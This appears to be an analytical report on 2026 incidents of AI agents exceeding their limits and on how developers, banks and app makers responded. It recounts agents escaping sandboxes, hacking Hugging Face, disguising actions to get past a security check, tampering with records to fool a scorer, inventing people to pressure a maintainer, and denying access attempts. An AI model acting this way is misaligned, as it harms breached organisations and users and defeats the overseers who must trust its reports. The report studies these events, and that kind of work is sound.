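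Fatimah's (2026) headline, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, attributes the claim to OpenAI, but the article quotes Altman calling the event a "significant security incident". OpenAI's August post describes the agents' behaviour as "misaligned".

Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, quotes Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, who rejects the word "rogue." "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he says. "It's not gone rogue." TechCentral.ie's *Agentic AI* mocks people who took the word to mean that the end of the world had begun. Shakeel Hashim uses it in a Guardian column, which appears in SoylentNews' *OpenAI's Rogue Agents are a Wake-up Call*, but writes that the models were not malicious. He and Woodward mostly agree about what happened, but not on whether "rogue" describes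 it.

Woodward is right that the agents did not rebel, because they were still trying to do well on OpenAI's test. But OpenAI had told them to complete it in a particular way, and "it did it" leaves that out. Willison's preferred term, "accidental cyberattack", is accurate about OpenAI, which did not intend to attack anyone, but the agents had coordinated their steps for days, so those steps were hardly accidental. "Out of scope" is duller than either term, but it describes the breach without suggesting a motive.

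"Escape" is a fair description of agents that got past their isolation, but it is misleading for Anthropic's models, which were already online. The word can also suggest that a model has moved somewhere else. The July agents reached other companies' systems while their models kept running at OpenAI. Newton warns that a model might eventually copy its weights, the numbers that make up the model, to another computer, which would be an escape in a much stronger sense.

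"Deception" raises more factual questions. The agents at Hugging Face that tampered with their own records were trying to fool an automated scorer, as far as their written reasoning shows. Whether anyone can deceive a program depends largely on how the word is defined. AISI's agent that invented several people to pressure a software maintainer is a clearer case, because a real person received its messages.

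A false statement alone doesn't show deception. Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* describes tests of xAI's assistant Grok Bot by NewCore, a company that sells security for AI agents. The assistant denied having tried to open employees' apps, but its history contained no record of the attempts, so it may have lacked the information to answer correctly. Its denial was still unhelpful to the people trying to find out what it had done.

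Much of the anger about these words concerns responsibility. Higgins argues that "rogue" gives companies "an out from their responsibility", and Khlaaf calls talk of autonomy "a convenient framing" for OpenAI. Similarly, Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, told the Daily Caller News Foundation that when a dog bites someone, the owner is responsible and can't say "not my fault, the dog went rogue."

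Higgins thinks AI cannot act independently, so its makers must be responsible for what it does. Schneier's comparison to a dog does not depend on that claim, since a dog does act independently and its owner is still responsible. His position is therefore easier to defend, because evidence that agents act independently would not weaken it. Newton similarly argues that AI companies can be responsible for their models without fully controlling them.

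The dog comparison works best when one company fills every role, as OpenAI did in July. In everyday use, one company may train the model, another may build it into a product, and a customer may connect it to an inbox. Evgeny Zaretskov, security chief at the software company SOFTSWISS, told ITPro that accountability stays with the organisation that chose the agent and decided what authority to give it. Schneier blames the corporations that release agents. Both could be right in the same case, and the comparison does not show how to divide the blame between the company that released the agent and the organisation that chose it.

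### Whether tests without safeguards say anything about products

This dispute is about facts, unlike the argument over the word "rogue". The main evidence that the July behaviour would rarely appear in a product is OpenAI's claim that its product harness and system prompt can reduce attacks on infrastructure more than a hundredfold. AISI also thinks the usual filters would probably have blocked much of what Astra did.

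A test in October points the other way. Trajectory Labs, an AI testing company, wanted to see whether agents would repeat the July behaviour with safeguards on. It gave Google's Gemini 4 Argon an impossible task and kept the safeguards that apply when customers connect their own software to the model. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, agents searched the live website of Epoch AI, a research non-profit, for benchmark answers that did not exist. They looked for passwords and used false identities to ask employees for answers. Both organisations say the agents did not reach any private data.

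This shows that a commercial model's safeguards do not always stop an agent from trying. It does not show that such attempts are common, because Trajectory Labs gave the agents a task they could not complete and often told them "NEVER stop, NEVER give up". Few customers would do both on purpose, though some might set an impossible task without realising it. The results are for Google's model, so they can't confirm or refute OpenAI's figure for its own product.

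Complaints about finished products describe milder behaviour. A Meta employee reported that the company's assistant, Muse, had reminded them to answer a private message in Signal, an encrypted messaging app, although they had not knowingly given it access. Meta called such cases isolated and said that hallucinations, the false statements models sometimes produce, had caused several of the reported actions. In NewCore's tests, two Grok Bot agents tried 31 times in five days to reach apps on employees' accounts and failed each time. One agent's owner had told it four times not to act on its own, but the next morning it tried every app it had ever been connected to.

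NewCore has a commercial reason to publicise such results, but the results fit what other users report. Agents in products sometimes continue after a person has said no. There is much less public evidence that they mount long attacks on outside companies with a product's safeguards in place. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode, expects that for now people are more likely to be harmed by someone deliberately using AI to hack them than by an agent acting on its own, though he thinks the second threat is growing.

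Running the same tasks with and without a product's safeguards, and publishing both rates instead of only their ratio, would do much to settle this.

### Whether developers gain from alarming stories

Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, says in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that OpenAI's July notice "was very obviously a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". Khlaaf similarly thinks that talk of autonomy lets OpenAI present its models as "extremely powerful and unstoppable". The timing adds to the suspicion, since Altman was in Washington a week after the notice to push for a quick release of the company's latest model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026).

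Some people went further and told Newton that the affair was a marketing stunt. He calls this "ridiculous" because OpenAI's agents broke into a partner's systems and the company failed to notice for days. Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, but the evidence against a stunt does not depend on his account. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and reported it to law enforcement before it knew whose agents were responsible.

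The more modest suspicion, that OpenAI tried to make a real failure sound impressive, is quite plausible, since the notice combined an admission with an argument that models that can hack are useful. It is unclear whether OpenAI benefited. Newton doubts that any benefit outweighs the risk of a model that its maker can't control, and OpenAI says its response brought "significant cost and delays" to its research. California is also one of a dozen states now suing the company, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation.

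OpenAI's handling of the German wiki is also hard to explain as marketing. The company had a frightening story about its agents by the summer, but did not acknowledge it until outsiders had made it public.

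## How AI developers changed testing, training and release

OpenAI interrupted its work several times in 2026 because its agents had exceeded their limits or because a new model might be dangerous. Anthropic also halted some tests and training. Most of these stops were short and applied only to certain kinds of work. Several involved reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results.

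| What stopped | For how long | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: employees' use of a long-running model | Length not published; limited access returned some weeks before July 20 | The model got around its restrictions |
| OpenAI: research runs in which models could execute code or use the internet | From the discovery of the Hugging Face intrusion; runs returned one at a time | The intrusion |
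| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks, announced August 18 | The intrusion and Astra's hacking ability |
| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until August 28 | The intrusion and Astra's hacking ability |
| Anthropic: external hacking evaluations and some higher-risk training | Several weeks for the training, announced August 31 | Came after Claude's breaches of real organisations |
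| OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models | September 20 to October 1 | A research model reached the internet |
| OpenAI: the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October; reported shelved on September 28 | The model did not reliably stay in scope in internal tests |

### The model that spent an hour leaving its sandbox

The first pause involved a general-purpose model that OpenAI had designed to work alone for very long periods and that had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on July 20, describes what went wrong when the company tried the model internally. In one test, the model had to find a way to train a small language model in fewer steps. OpenAI told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging system. But the task came from a public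 benchmark, and the benchmark's instructions were to submit results on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model followed those instructions and spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox to do so. Earlier models had given up when they met the same barrier.

OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one by Claude Opus 4.7. The idea was harmless, but a trade secret or a customer's records could spread the same way, and deleting the post would not help much.

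In another test, the model tried to recover private solutions that other systems had submitted. When a security check blocked the attempt, the model disguised what it was doing and tried again, but it told the user that it was getting around the check. OpenAI concluded that a safeguard has to evaluate where a series of actions is heading, because each step can look acceptable by itself.

Before restoring access, OpenAI wrote new tests based on these failures and added monitoring that can pause a session and alert the user. It had also found that its models got worse at retaining instructions during long runs, so it trained this model to do so better. That training could help with cases like the one involving Summer Yue's inbox.

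OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. In one missed case, the model tried without good reason to log in to other employees' machines, and failed. "Low severity" fairly describes the damage, but many employers would take the same attempt by a person more seriously.

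OpenAI published this account on the day it connected its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. By then, it had known for weeks that a persistent model may look for a way out of its sandbox. The pause was a sensible response, and OpenAI also monitored employees' sessions with that model more closely. But it did not apply the lesson to its riskiest tests, and it ran the July hacking evaluation without monitoring the agents' reasoning.

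### Two causes for the August pause

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the August slowdown to the Hugging Face intrusion and, separately, to preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. A model can reach that level without ever exceeding its instructions.

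Some of the changes have only one of these causes. Immediately after the intrusion, OpenAI responded to the agents' behaviour by stopping research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. On August 7, OpenAI decided that Astra might be at the Critical level, and it began to require monitoring whenever Astra used tools. It also applied its strictest security rules to Astra and to all hacking-related work. OpenAI gives Astra's capability as the reason, and it would probably have needed such rules even without the intrusion at Hugging Face. OpenAI cites both developments as reasons for the two-week training pause, and its account does not show whether either would have been enough alone.

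eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* points out that the pause was narrower than the word implies. It applied to reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release, whereas most of the July attackers ran on an internal research model. OpenAI dealt with that model separately by quarantining it. The hold on the largest planned run was potentially more costly. OpenAI said it would first use smaller runs to check how the model behaved and whether the safeguards worked. It later said that it had restarted the large run on August 28, ten days after announcing the hold.

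OpenAI describes the cost and delays as great but gives few figures. It estimates that the extra monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the models it monitors. This is a large, ongoing expense, and a competitor that skipped the monitoring could do more work with the same machines.

On August 31, a month after disclosing that its models had broken into real organisations during hacking tests, Anthropic announced a halt to external evaluations of that kind and a pause in some higher-risk training. The halt addressed the immediate problem, a faulty configuration at an outside partner. The training pause suggests that Anthropic saw the configuration as only part of the problem, and in September it also blamed flaws in the models.

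### The September pause and what has resumed

Despite the August changes, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access in September. OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models for 11 days. This was a lower threshold for stopping work than in June, when responders had let the evaluation continue.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. In some cases they moved between systems and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed these flaws, restricted internet access and resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company says it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while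 hiding what they were doing. This suggests that easy escapes are unlikely, but the July agents had days to look for difficult ones.

OpenAI announced on October 23 that it had resumed training about three weeks earlier. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research reported several further vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, which they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them that it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that neither group had verified the fixes. OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised actions by its agents and was still reviewing its models' past activity, so it had resumed training before it knew the full extent of what earlier models had done.

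Of these changes, the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra relates most directly to agents exceeding their limits. On September 28, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release after internal safety tests. The reported concern was whether the model stayed within what it was authorised to do, rather than how well it could hack. Work on the Astra line continued, and AISI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra by December. If OpenAI published how often GPT-6.1 overstepped and what rate it would accept, outsiders could judge later versions against both figures.

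### OpenAI's new working rules

OpenAI now requires stronger isolation for code its models write, and it has designed its networks so that one compromised service should not by itself open a path to the internet. It has also removed some services that many runs shared, a kind of weakness the July agents exploited. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools.

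The rules on stopping a run have changed more fundamentally. After the most serious kind of alert, OpenAI expects its safety, security and research staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under this rule, staff should have paused the activity that set off the June 27 alert, provided that the alert was rated serious enough, because responders had confirmed that the activity was real. OpenAI is also clarifying who may stop a run and who must approve its restart, and it eventually wants severe problems to trigger an automatic shutdown. Staff still have some discretion because they are only expected to pause, and the test will be whether they do so when an alert arrives during an expensive run shortly before a launch.

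In its August post, OpenAI also says that its training now rewards models for asking for clarification or stopping safely when a task is broken or impossible. Other training exercises teach models to distrust instructions from agents with no authority over them, and to keep to their original permissions even after they find someone's login details.

Rewarding models for stopping when a task is impossible addresses a cause of the July attack that better isolation does not, and the benefit should carry over to products. But it is difficult to do well. A model may learn to give up on hard tasks that it could have solved, and customers pay for agents that persist. The people designing the rewards also have to know which tasks are impossible, and some of the ExploitGym tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved may have a solution that nobody has found.

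### Calls for a slower pace

On July 28, a week after OpenAI admitted its role in the intrusion, more than 1,100 people signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", where "frontier" means the most capable models. The blog Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* credits what appears to be the same letter mainly to two AI policy groups, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI. Collecting so many signatures usually takes more than a week, so the organisers may well have started before anyone knew whose agents had attacked Hugging Face. If so, the incident did not prompt the letter, though it did give it a larger audience.

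Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took up the same phrase on September 12 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which argues that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. His reasons are that AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, which could accelerate progress, and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face could have done far more damage had they been more capable. He warns that within six to twelve months, powerful misaligned agents might build lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. The actual incidents caused nothing on that scale.

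The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, so that they can check its practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

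Amodei thinks that delaying critical capabilities by even one or two years could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to work on alignment. He is not asking anyone to stop training, and he does not want a slowdown to let China overtake the United States and its allies. That condition will make the third step harder to negotiate.

Sam Altman agreed within days and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, also endorsed the essay but, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, thinks research is unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding releases would not have prevented the July intrusion, which began in an internal test.

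Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, disagreed with the call for a collective slowdown. On September 15 he implied that it was unnecessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. Companies can hold back without an agreement, as Meta did and as OpenAI and Anthropic had done in August. But Amodei is concerned that commercial competition puts companies that do this at a disadvantage. A company that delays a model for a few weeks might not accept a year's delay while its rivals continued.

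Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself. He notes that Anthropic is ahead and preparing to sell shares to the public. An agreed slowdown could help a leading company keep its lead. That doesn't make Amodei's argument wrong, but it is a good reason not to let the leading companies set the limits alone. Amodei also wants legislation, and proposes voluntary standards in the meantime because laws take time to pass.

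The second and third steps need governments, whose early responses were discouraging. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and Beijing dismissed the proposal as Cold War thinking. Companies can take only the first step on their own, so that step is the best measure of whether they meant what they said in September.

### Which companies have admitted evaluators

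The case for putting evaluators inside a company is strong. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face problem because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research's business is evaluating models, so it gains from this conclusion, but the facts support it. Outsiders traditionally tested models shortly before release, so nobody would have scheduled such a test for an internal model.

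Anthropic appears to have kept its pledge, at least in part. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) says that a team from METR has begun receiving employee-like access and will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early discussions with several others, including Hugging Face. Outsiders can better judge the access once METR reports on it.

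Accenture is a weaker choice of evaluator. Anthropic pays for Accenture's evaluation work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic lists independence among the qualities an evaluator needs. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that such firms should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture would not meet.

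OpenAI announced four pilot projects on November 16. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to study whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR is assessing alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce, a research group, is spending six weeks reviewing how well the company's own tests capture behaviour such as deception and reward hacking. Goodfire is examining what happens inside models during training.

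Critics say this falls short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, one of the researchers who found the German wiki, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack. Apollo's staff may speak freely only with people OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to work more closely with them.

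The restriction on conversations matters because employees know about problems that nobody has written down. The leaders who handled the July outage, for example, had not heard about the message board, and an evaluator who could talk to anyone might have told them. Tomek Korbak, OpenAI's former technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly. OpenAI had recently fired him and two other safety employees, so he may have a grievance, but he also knows better than most what outside investigators need.

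Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots because the partners are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to accept them, but concludes, rightly it seems, that the pilots do not meet Altman's commitment. He also notes that OpenAI presents them as fulfilling the White House accord, a voluntary agreement that leading AI companies signed in late September, without mentioning Altman's earlier and stronger commitment. The accord is therefore OpenAI's stated reason for the programme, although it would be hard to explain either without the summer's incidents.

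The four firms are not equally independent. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, so it is more like a specialist contractor than an auditor. OpenAI had also discussed buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information cited in IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*. Anthropic invested $1 million in the company in 2025. Goodfire's work may still make models safer, but the public should not treat its findings as an outside assessment.

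OpenAI can remove confidential information from what the assessors publish. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which partly protects against abuse of that power. Readers would then at least know which parts of the company Apollo could not examine.

### Decisions that point the other way

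In February 2026, before any of these pauses, Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to news reports, the new policy no longer requires a pause when Anthropic lacks a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic made this change months before it knew about its models' breaches, so it was not responding to them. It halted some training in August, which shows that it will sometimes pause without such a promise. The weaker policy matters most in a close race, when a pause would put the company at a greater disadvantage.

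Amodei returned to the subject in November, writing that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz, who quotes the passage in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, grants that it sometimes does, but objects that Anthropic is still racing towards superintelligence while it tries to set a good example, and that this encourages its competitors to race as well. Anthropic can both set a good example and encourage racing, and slowing its schedule would be better evidence of restraint than publishing another essay.

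The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team in July and moved its senior members to other groups. The team judged whether models could cause catastrophic harm. The reported reason was "streamlining" (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*). But an OpenAI spokesperson told ETV Bharat, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that the research leaders for hacking, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026).

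The two accounts conflict less than the denial suggests, since specialists in several groups could still report to one person. It is unclear whether any single group assesses a model's risks as a whole. The reorganisation moved the people responsible for judging severe risks in July, the same month as the Hugging Face intrusion, but neither account connects the two events.

Developers have also continued to launch agents for the general public, including Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots. These launches are compatible with stricter rules for research, because the July agents lacked many of the safeguards that products have. But tighter isolation in a laboratory does little to protect someone who deliberately connects an agent to their email. That person depends on the model's training, the permissions built into the product, and the limits set by the bank, shop or app the agent uses.

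## How banks, app makers and other businesses limit agents

In October 2026, several of the largest US banks and brokers said they would not let outside AI agents operate customers' accounts. Jamie Dimon, chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, spoke first, on an earnings call on October 13. "You don't want rogue agents, and there could be thousands of them," he told an analyst. He thought letting in just any outside agent was too risky for clients and the bank. According to the transcript cited in ABC Money's *Dimon says JPMorgan will not let outside AI agents into customer accounts* (2026), he also said that JPMorgan uses agents internally and is "not against agents or for agents".

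According to Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts*, the bank confirmed the same day that it already blocked such agents, so Dimon was defending an existing policy. Other institutions explained their own policies over the following days. Most details in the table come from The National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) and The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* (2026).

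| Institution | Date | Policy on outside agents |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | October 13 | May read some data through approved connectors, but may not log in as the customer, send money or pay bills |
| Bank of America | October 14 | Limited access to consumer deposits while the bank works out who is liable for agents' payments |
| Citigroup | October 16 | May not log in or make transactions; limited read-only access through some approved providers |
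| Charles Schwab | October 16 | Blocks unauthorised agents; developing connections that can read data but not move money |
| Morgan Stanley | Reported October 22 | Blocks outside agents from its platforms |
| Wells Fargo | Terms effective November 24 | Allows agents at the customer's own risk |

Most of these statements came before the reports of agents misbehaving inside bank accounts. On October 22, Axios reported that banks had found agents operating in customers' accounts, and that some seemed to go beyond their instructions. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* adds that many of these customers had handed over their login details, and that some agents had contacted bank call centres. The published reports don't show that any agent called a bank without being asked to.

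The claims come from unnamed people. Morgan Stanley told Axios that it had not seen rogue agents on its platforms, and Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* notes that there are no confirmed reports of customers losing money. There was little public evidence of harm, and the banks were mostly responding to a risk.

### An agent with the customer's password

An agent that logs in with a customer's password has the same permissions as the customer. Suppose a woman gives her agent her password and asks whether her rent has gone out. The agent notices that her current account is nearly empty and moves $400 into it from her savings. The bank receives a correct password and a transfer between two accounts in the same name. It would receive the same if she had asked for the transfer, or if a thief with her password was moving her money into one account before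 taking it. The three cases differ in what the woman asked for, which the bank never sees.

The National Law Review says a bank's systems can't distinguish such an agent from the customer. But a banking source told Reuters that banks typically spot and block transactions by agents that use customers' credentials. Both may be partly right. A bank can presumably recognise some well-known agents by how they behave or where they connect from, but it can't count the ones it fails to recognise. Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, said his firm blocks attempts in the "tens and twenties" each week, but that figure is weak evidence of how many got through.

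A bank can also detect an agent without knowing whether the customer authorised what it did. The same banking source cautioned that an agent's activity is not automatically unauthorised if the account holder volunteered the login details. In that case, the customer has let the agent in without the bank's agreement, but this doesn't establish whether the customer wanted a particular transfer.

Approved connectors avoid some of this because the bank knows it is dealing with software and can decide what the software may do. Some services still rely on screen scraping, in which a program logs in as the customer and copies what the page displays. JPMorgan's finance chief, Jeremy Barnum, said of screen scraping on the October earnings call, "It is not secure," according to NDTV Profit's *JPMorgan's AI Restrictions Explained*. Schwab plans to let outside agents retrieve balances and do research.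 The technical standard it will use does not make a connection read-only, so Schwab must set that limit through its own permissions.

Read-only access prevents an agent from making unwanted payments, but the agent can still leak what it reads. In October, a technology executive who had connected xAI's assistant, Grok Bot, to his bank account found that it had posted his personal banking information in a company Slack channel, according to Cybernews' *Grok Bot kept trying to access company data*.

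### Deposits and liability

Banks also have money at stake. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo Global Management, has warned that agents could automatically move household cash from current accounts, which pay about 0.1 percent, into alternatives that pay between 3.3 and 5 percent. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. Paying 3 percent on that money would cost them about $47 billion a year, close to half their combined earnings.

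*JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (The Paypers, 2026) describes JPMorgan's pilot of its own tool, Smart Cash, which forecasts a customer's cash flow and moves funds to earn the most interest. The bank evidently accepts software moving a customer's money if the bank runs it. That position is consistent with caution, because JPMorgan can test and monitor its own tool, and also with a wish to protect its deposits.

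Allowing agents to read but not to pay serves both purposes, so the October policies can't show which mattered more. A better test would be whether banks let an agent transfer a customer's money, with her confirmation, to her own account at another bank. Such a transfer carries little risk of theft, but it is the kind that Slok describes. If banks still refuse it once they have settled who is liable for agents' mistakes, the commercial explanation will look much stronger.

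Some banks have already changed their terms to try to make customers liable for what agents do. Under Wells Fargo's new terms, every transaction that an agent starts counts as authorised by the customer, and the bank has no duty to monitor agents. Under JPMorgan's updated agreement, effective January 1, 2027, a customer who gives an agent access authorises everything it does. In the rent example, the woman asked only for information, but under either agreement the transfer would have counted as authorised. A bank can reasonably object to paying for a mistake by software it did not choose. But these terms remove the distinction between giving an agent access and approving its actions, and customers are poorly placed to bear the risk because they can't inspect the agent either. Whether the terms are enforceable will depend on the law, which officials think may need clarifying.

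Bank of America wants a person to approve money leaving an account. It is also working with agent providers on cases where customers cannot trace money an agent has moved. Requiring approval for payments is sensible, but people in Yan's experiment often approved requests that had nothing to do with the task. A bank that relied on approval would need to make each request easy to understand.

Meta's agent, Muse, comes with free cover of up to $1,000 a claim for purchases, including damage, loss and price drops. The published description of the cover does not clearly include the most relevant loss, a purchase the user never wanted. Meta's terms of service also hold users responsible for the agent's actions. One Meta employee reported that Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission.

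### Muse and private messages on Signal

Muse appeared in September and passed 10 million downloads within weeks. In November, a Reuters article, carried by The Straits Times as *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*, reported on more than two dozen internal posts in which Meta employees described unwanted behaviour. One was from the employee whom Muse had reminded to answer a Signal message. A colleague replied that Muse had permission by default to read notifications on Android phones, which include the text of messages.

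Reuters then tried to reproduce the access with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute. Muse retrieved Signal messages on an Android phone and an Apple laptop by using broad permissions from its initial setup instead of Meta's official tool for connecting apps. An iPhone blocked the same requests. The testers had asked Muse to read the messages, so the tests show that it could do so but don't measure how often it does so unprompted. The evidence for unprompted access is the employees' posts.

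Meta called the cases isolated and said that Muse can reach other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant. It also offered hallucination as an explanation, which may apply to the employee who received two bank balances during a chat about fishing, since Reuters could not establish whether the figures were real. According to UA.News' *Meta employees reported possible access by Muse AI agent to Signal chats*, Meta also told Ars Technica that its staff and the public use different versions of Muse, so some of the faults may never have reached customers.

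Neither reply deals well with the Signal messages. The messages were real, and the tests reproduced the assistant's access to them. The permission argument is also weaker than it sounds. Someone who lets an assistant see notifications may expect it to mention a delivery but not to bring up a private conversation, and the other person in that conversation has not given permission.

Signal responded on November 20 by blocking screenshots on phones by default. Users see a prompt when the app detects an attempt, and they can turn the protection off. The Korea Times' *Signal restricts screenshots to block AI agents from reading messages* (2026) reports that Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, called the measures "incomplete". According to Engadget's *Signal now blocks screenshots by default to stymie AI agents*, the block does not stop an agent from reading notifications or files, does not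 apply on Macs, and does not protect messages received by someone who has turned it off.

Those gaps include both routes that Reuters documented. On Android, Muse read notifications. On the laptop, it used screenshots, which Signal says it can't reliably block on a Mac. Signal's change is aimed more at assistants built into the phone, such as Apple's Siri AI and Google's Gemini Intelligence. Apple did more to limit Muse by closing the laptop route in a system update that week, although the update also added permissions that give agents similar abilities with more warnings.

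Signal wants a standard way for an app to declare itself off limits to agents. Agent developers would honour the declaration and operating systems would enforce it. This seems right, because an app can't reliably hide its contents from the system it runs on. Apple and Google said they were considering changes to give people more control.

### Grok Bot's background checks

The security company NewCore recorded 31 unrequested attempts by Grok Bot in five days of tests. NewCore had an interest in the result because it sells the gateway that caught the attempts. It announced in June that it had raised $66 million. The gateway also produced the only log of the attempts, so outsiders can't check the count against xAI's records.

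In NewCore's *xAI's Grok Bot Reached for Corporate Data Unprompted, Then Said It Hadn't* (2026), every request from an employee's agent to an app such as Gmail or Slack passes through a gateway, which can hold it until the owner approves it on a phone. Requests not approved within three minutes expire. After the first bot's requests appeared, NewCore set up a second bot on another account. Its owner gave it real work once and approved each read individually, with each approval covering only that request. The bot later tried to read data again without being asked, and those requests expired.

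xAI's reply is public only through NewCore. It confirmed that the requests came from a built-in feature that periodically checks connected apps for things to do. On November 12, eight days after NewCore first contacted support, xAI added a setting that lets administrators turn the feature off, but left it on by default. xAI's parent company did not answer questions from Ars Technica, according to UA.News' *Grok Bot AI agent sent 31 data access requests without user commands*.

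This confirmation makes the main finding credible despite NewCore's interest. It also shows that the checks were part of the product, so the bot was not breaking a rule its developer had set. When its owner turned down recurring check-ins, the bot replied that it would stop offering them, but that reply probably had no effect on the software that started the checks. As with Summer Yue's stop commands, the owner was giving instructions in a chat that did not control the process they were meant to stop. A company could fix this much more easily than it could fix a model's judgement, by putting an off switch where users can find it and recording background activity in the history they see.

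### Amazon against Perplexity and Muse

Amazon has used technical blocks and the courts. In September it blocked Muse from its store because the agent appeared to capture and store customers' credentials, according to PYMNTS's *Jamie Dimon Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents*. Amazon also has a commercial motive. According to The Indian Express, Perplexity says Amazon objects to Perplexity's shopping agent because agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising".

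The lawsuit that Amazon filed against Perplexity in November 2025 has been less effective. Amazon won a temporary ban in March, but it never took effect because the courts suspended it during Perplexity's appeal (Mondaq's *Who's Really At The Keyboard?*, 2026). The Ninth Circuit lifted the ban in August and left that ruling in place on September 10. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a company suing under the anti-hacking statute must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year. Amazon failed to meet the first requirement because the court decided that the shopper, rather than Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers.

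Amazon then amended its complaint. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports Amazon's allegation that Perplexity told the appeals court something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The August ruling rested partly on the finding that Perplexity's servers did not connect directly to Amazon's. If the allegation is about those connections and Amazon can prove it, the ruling would protect Perplexity much less.

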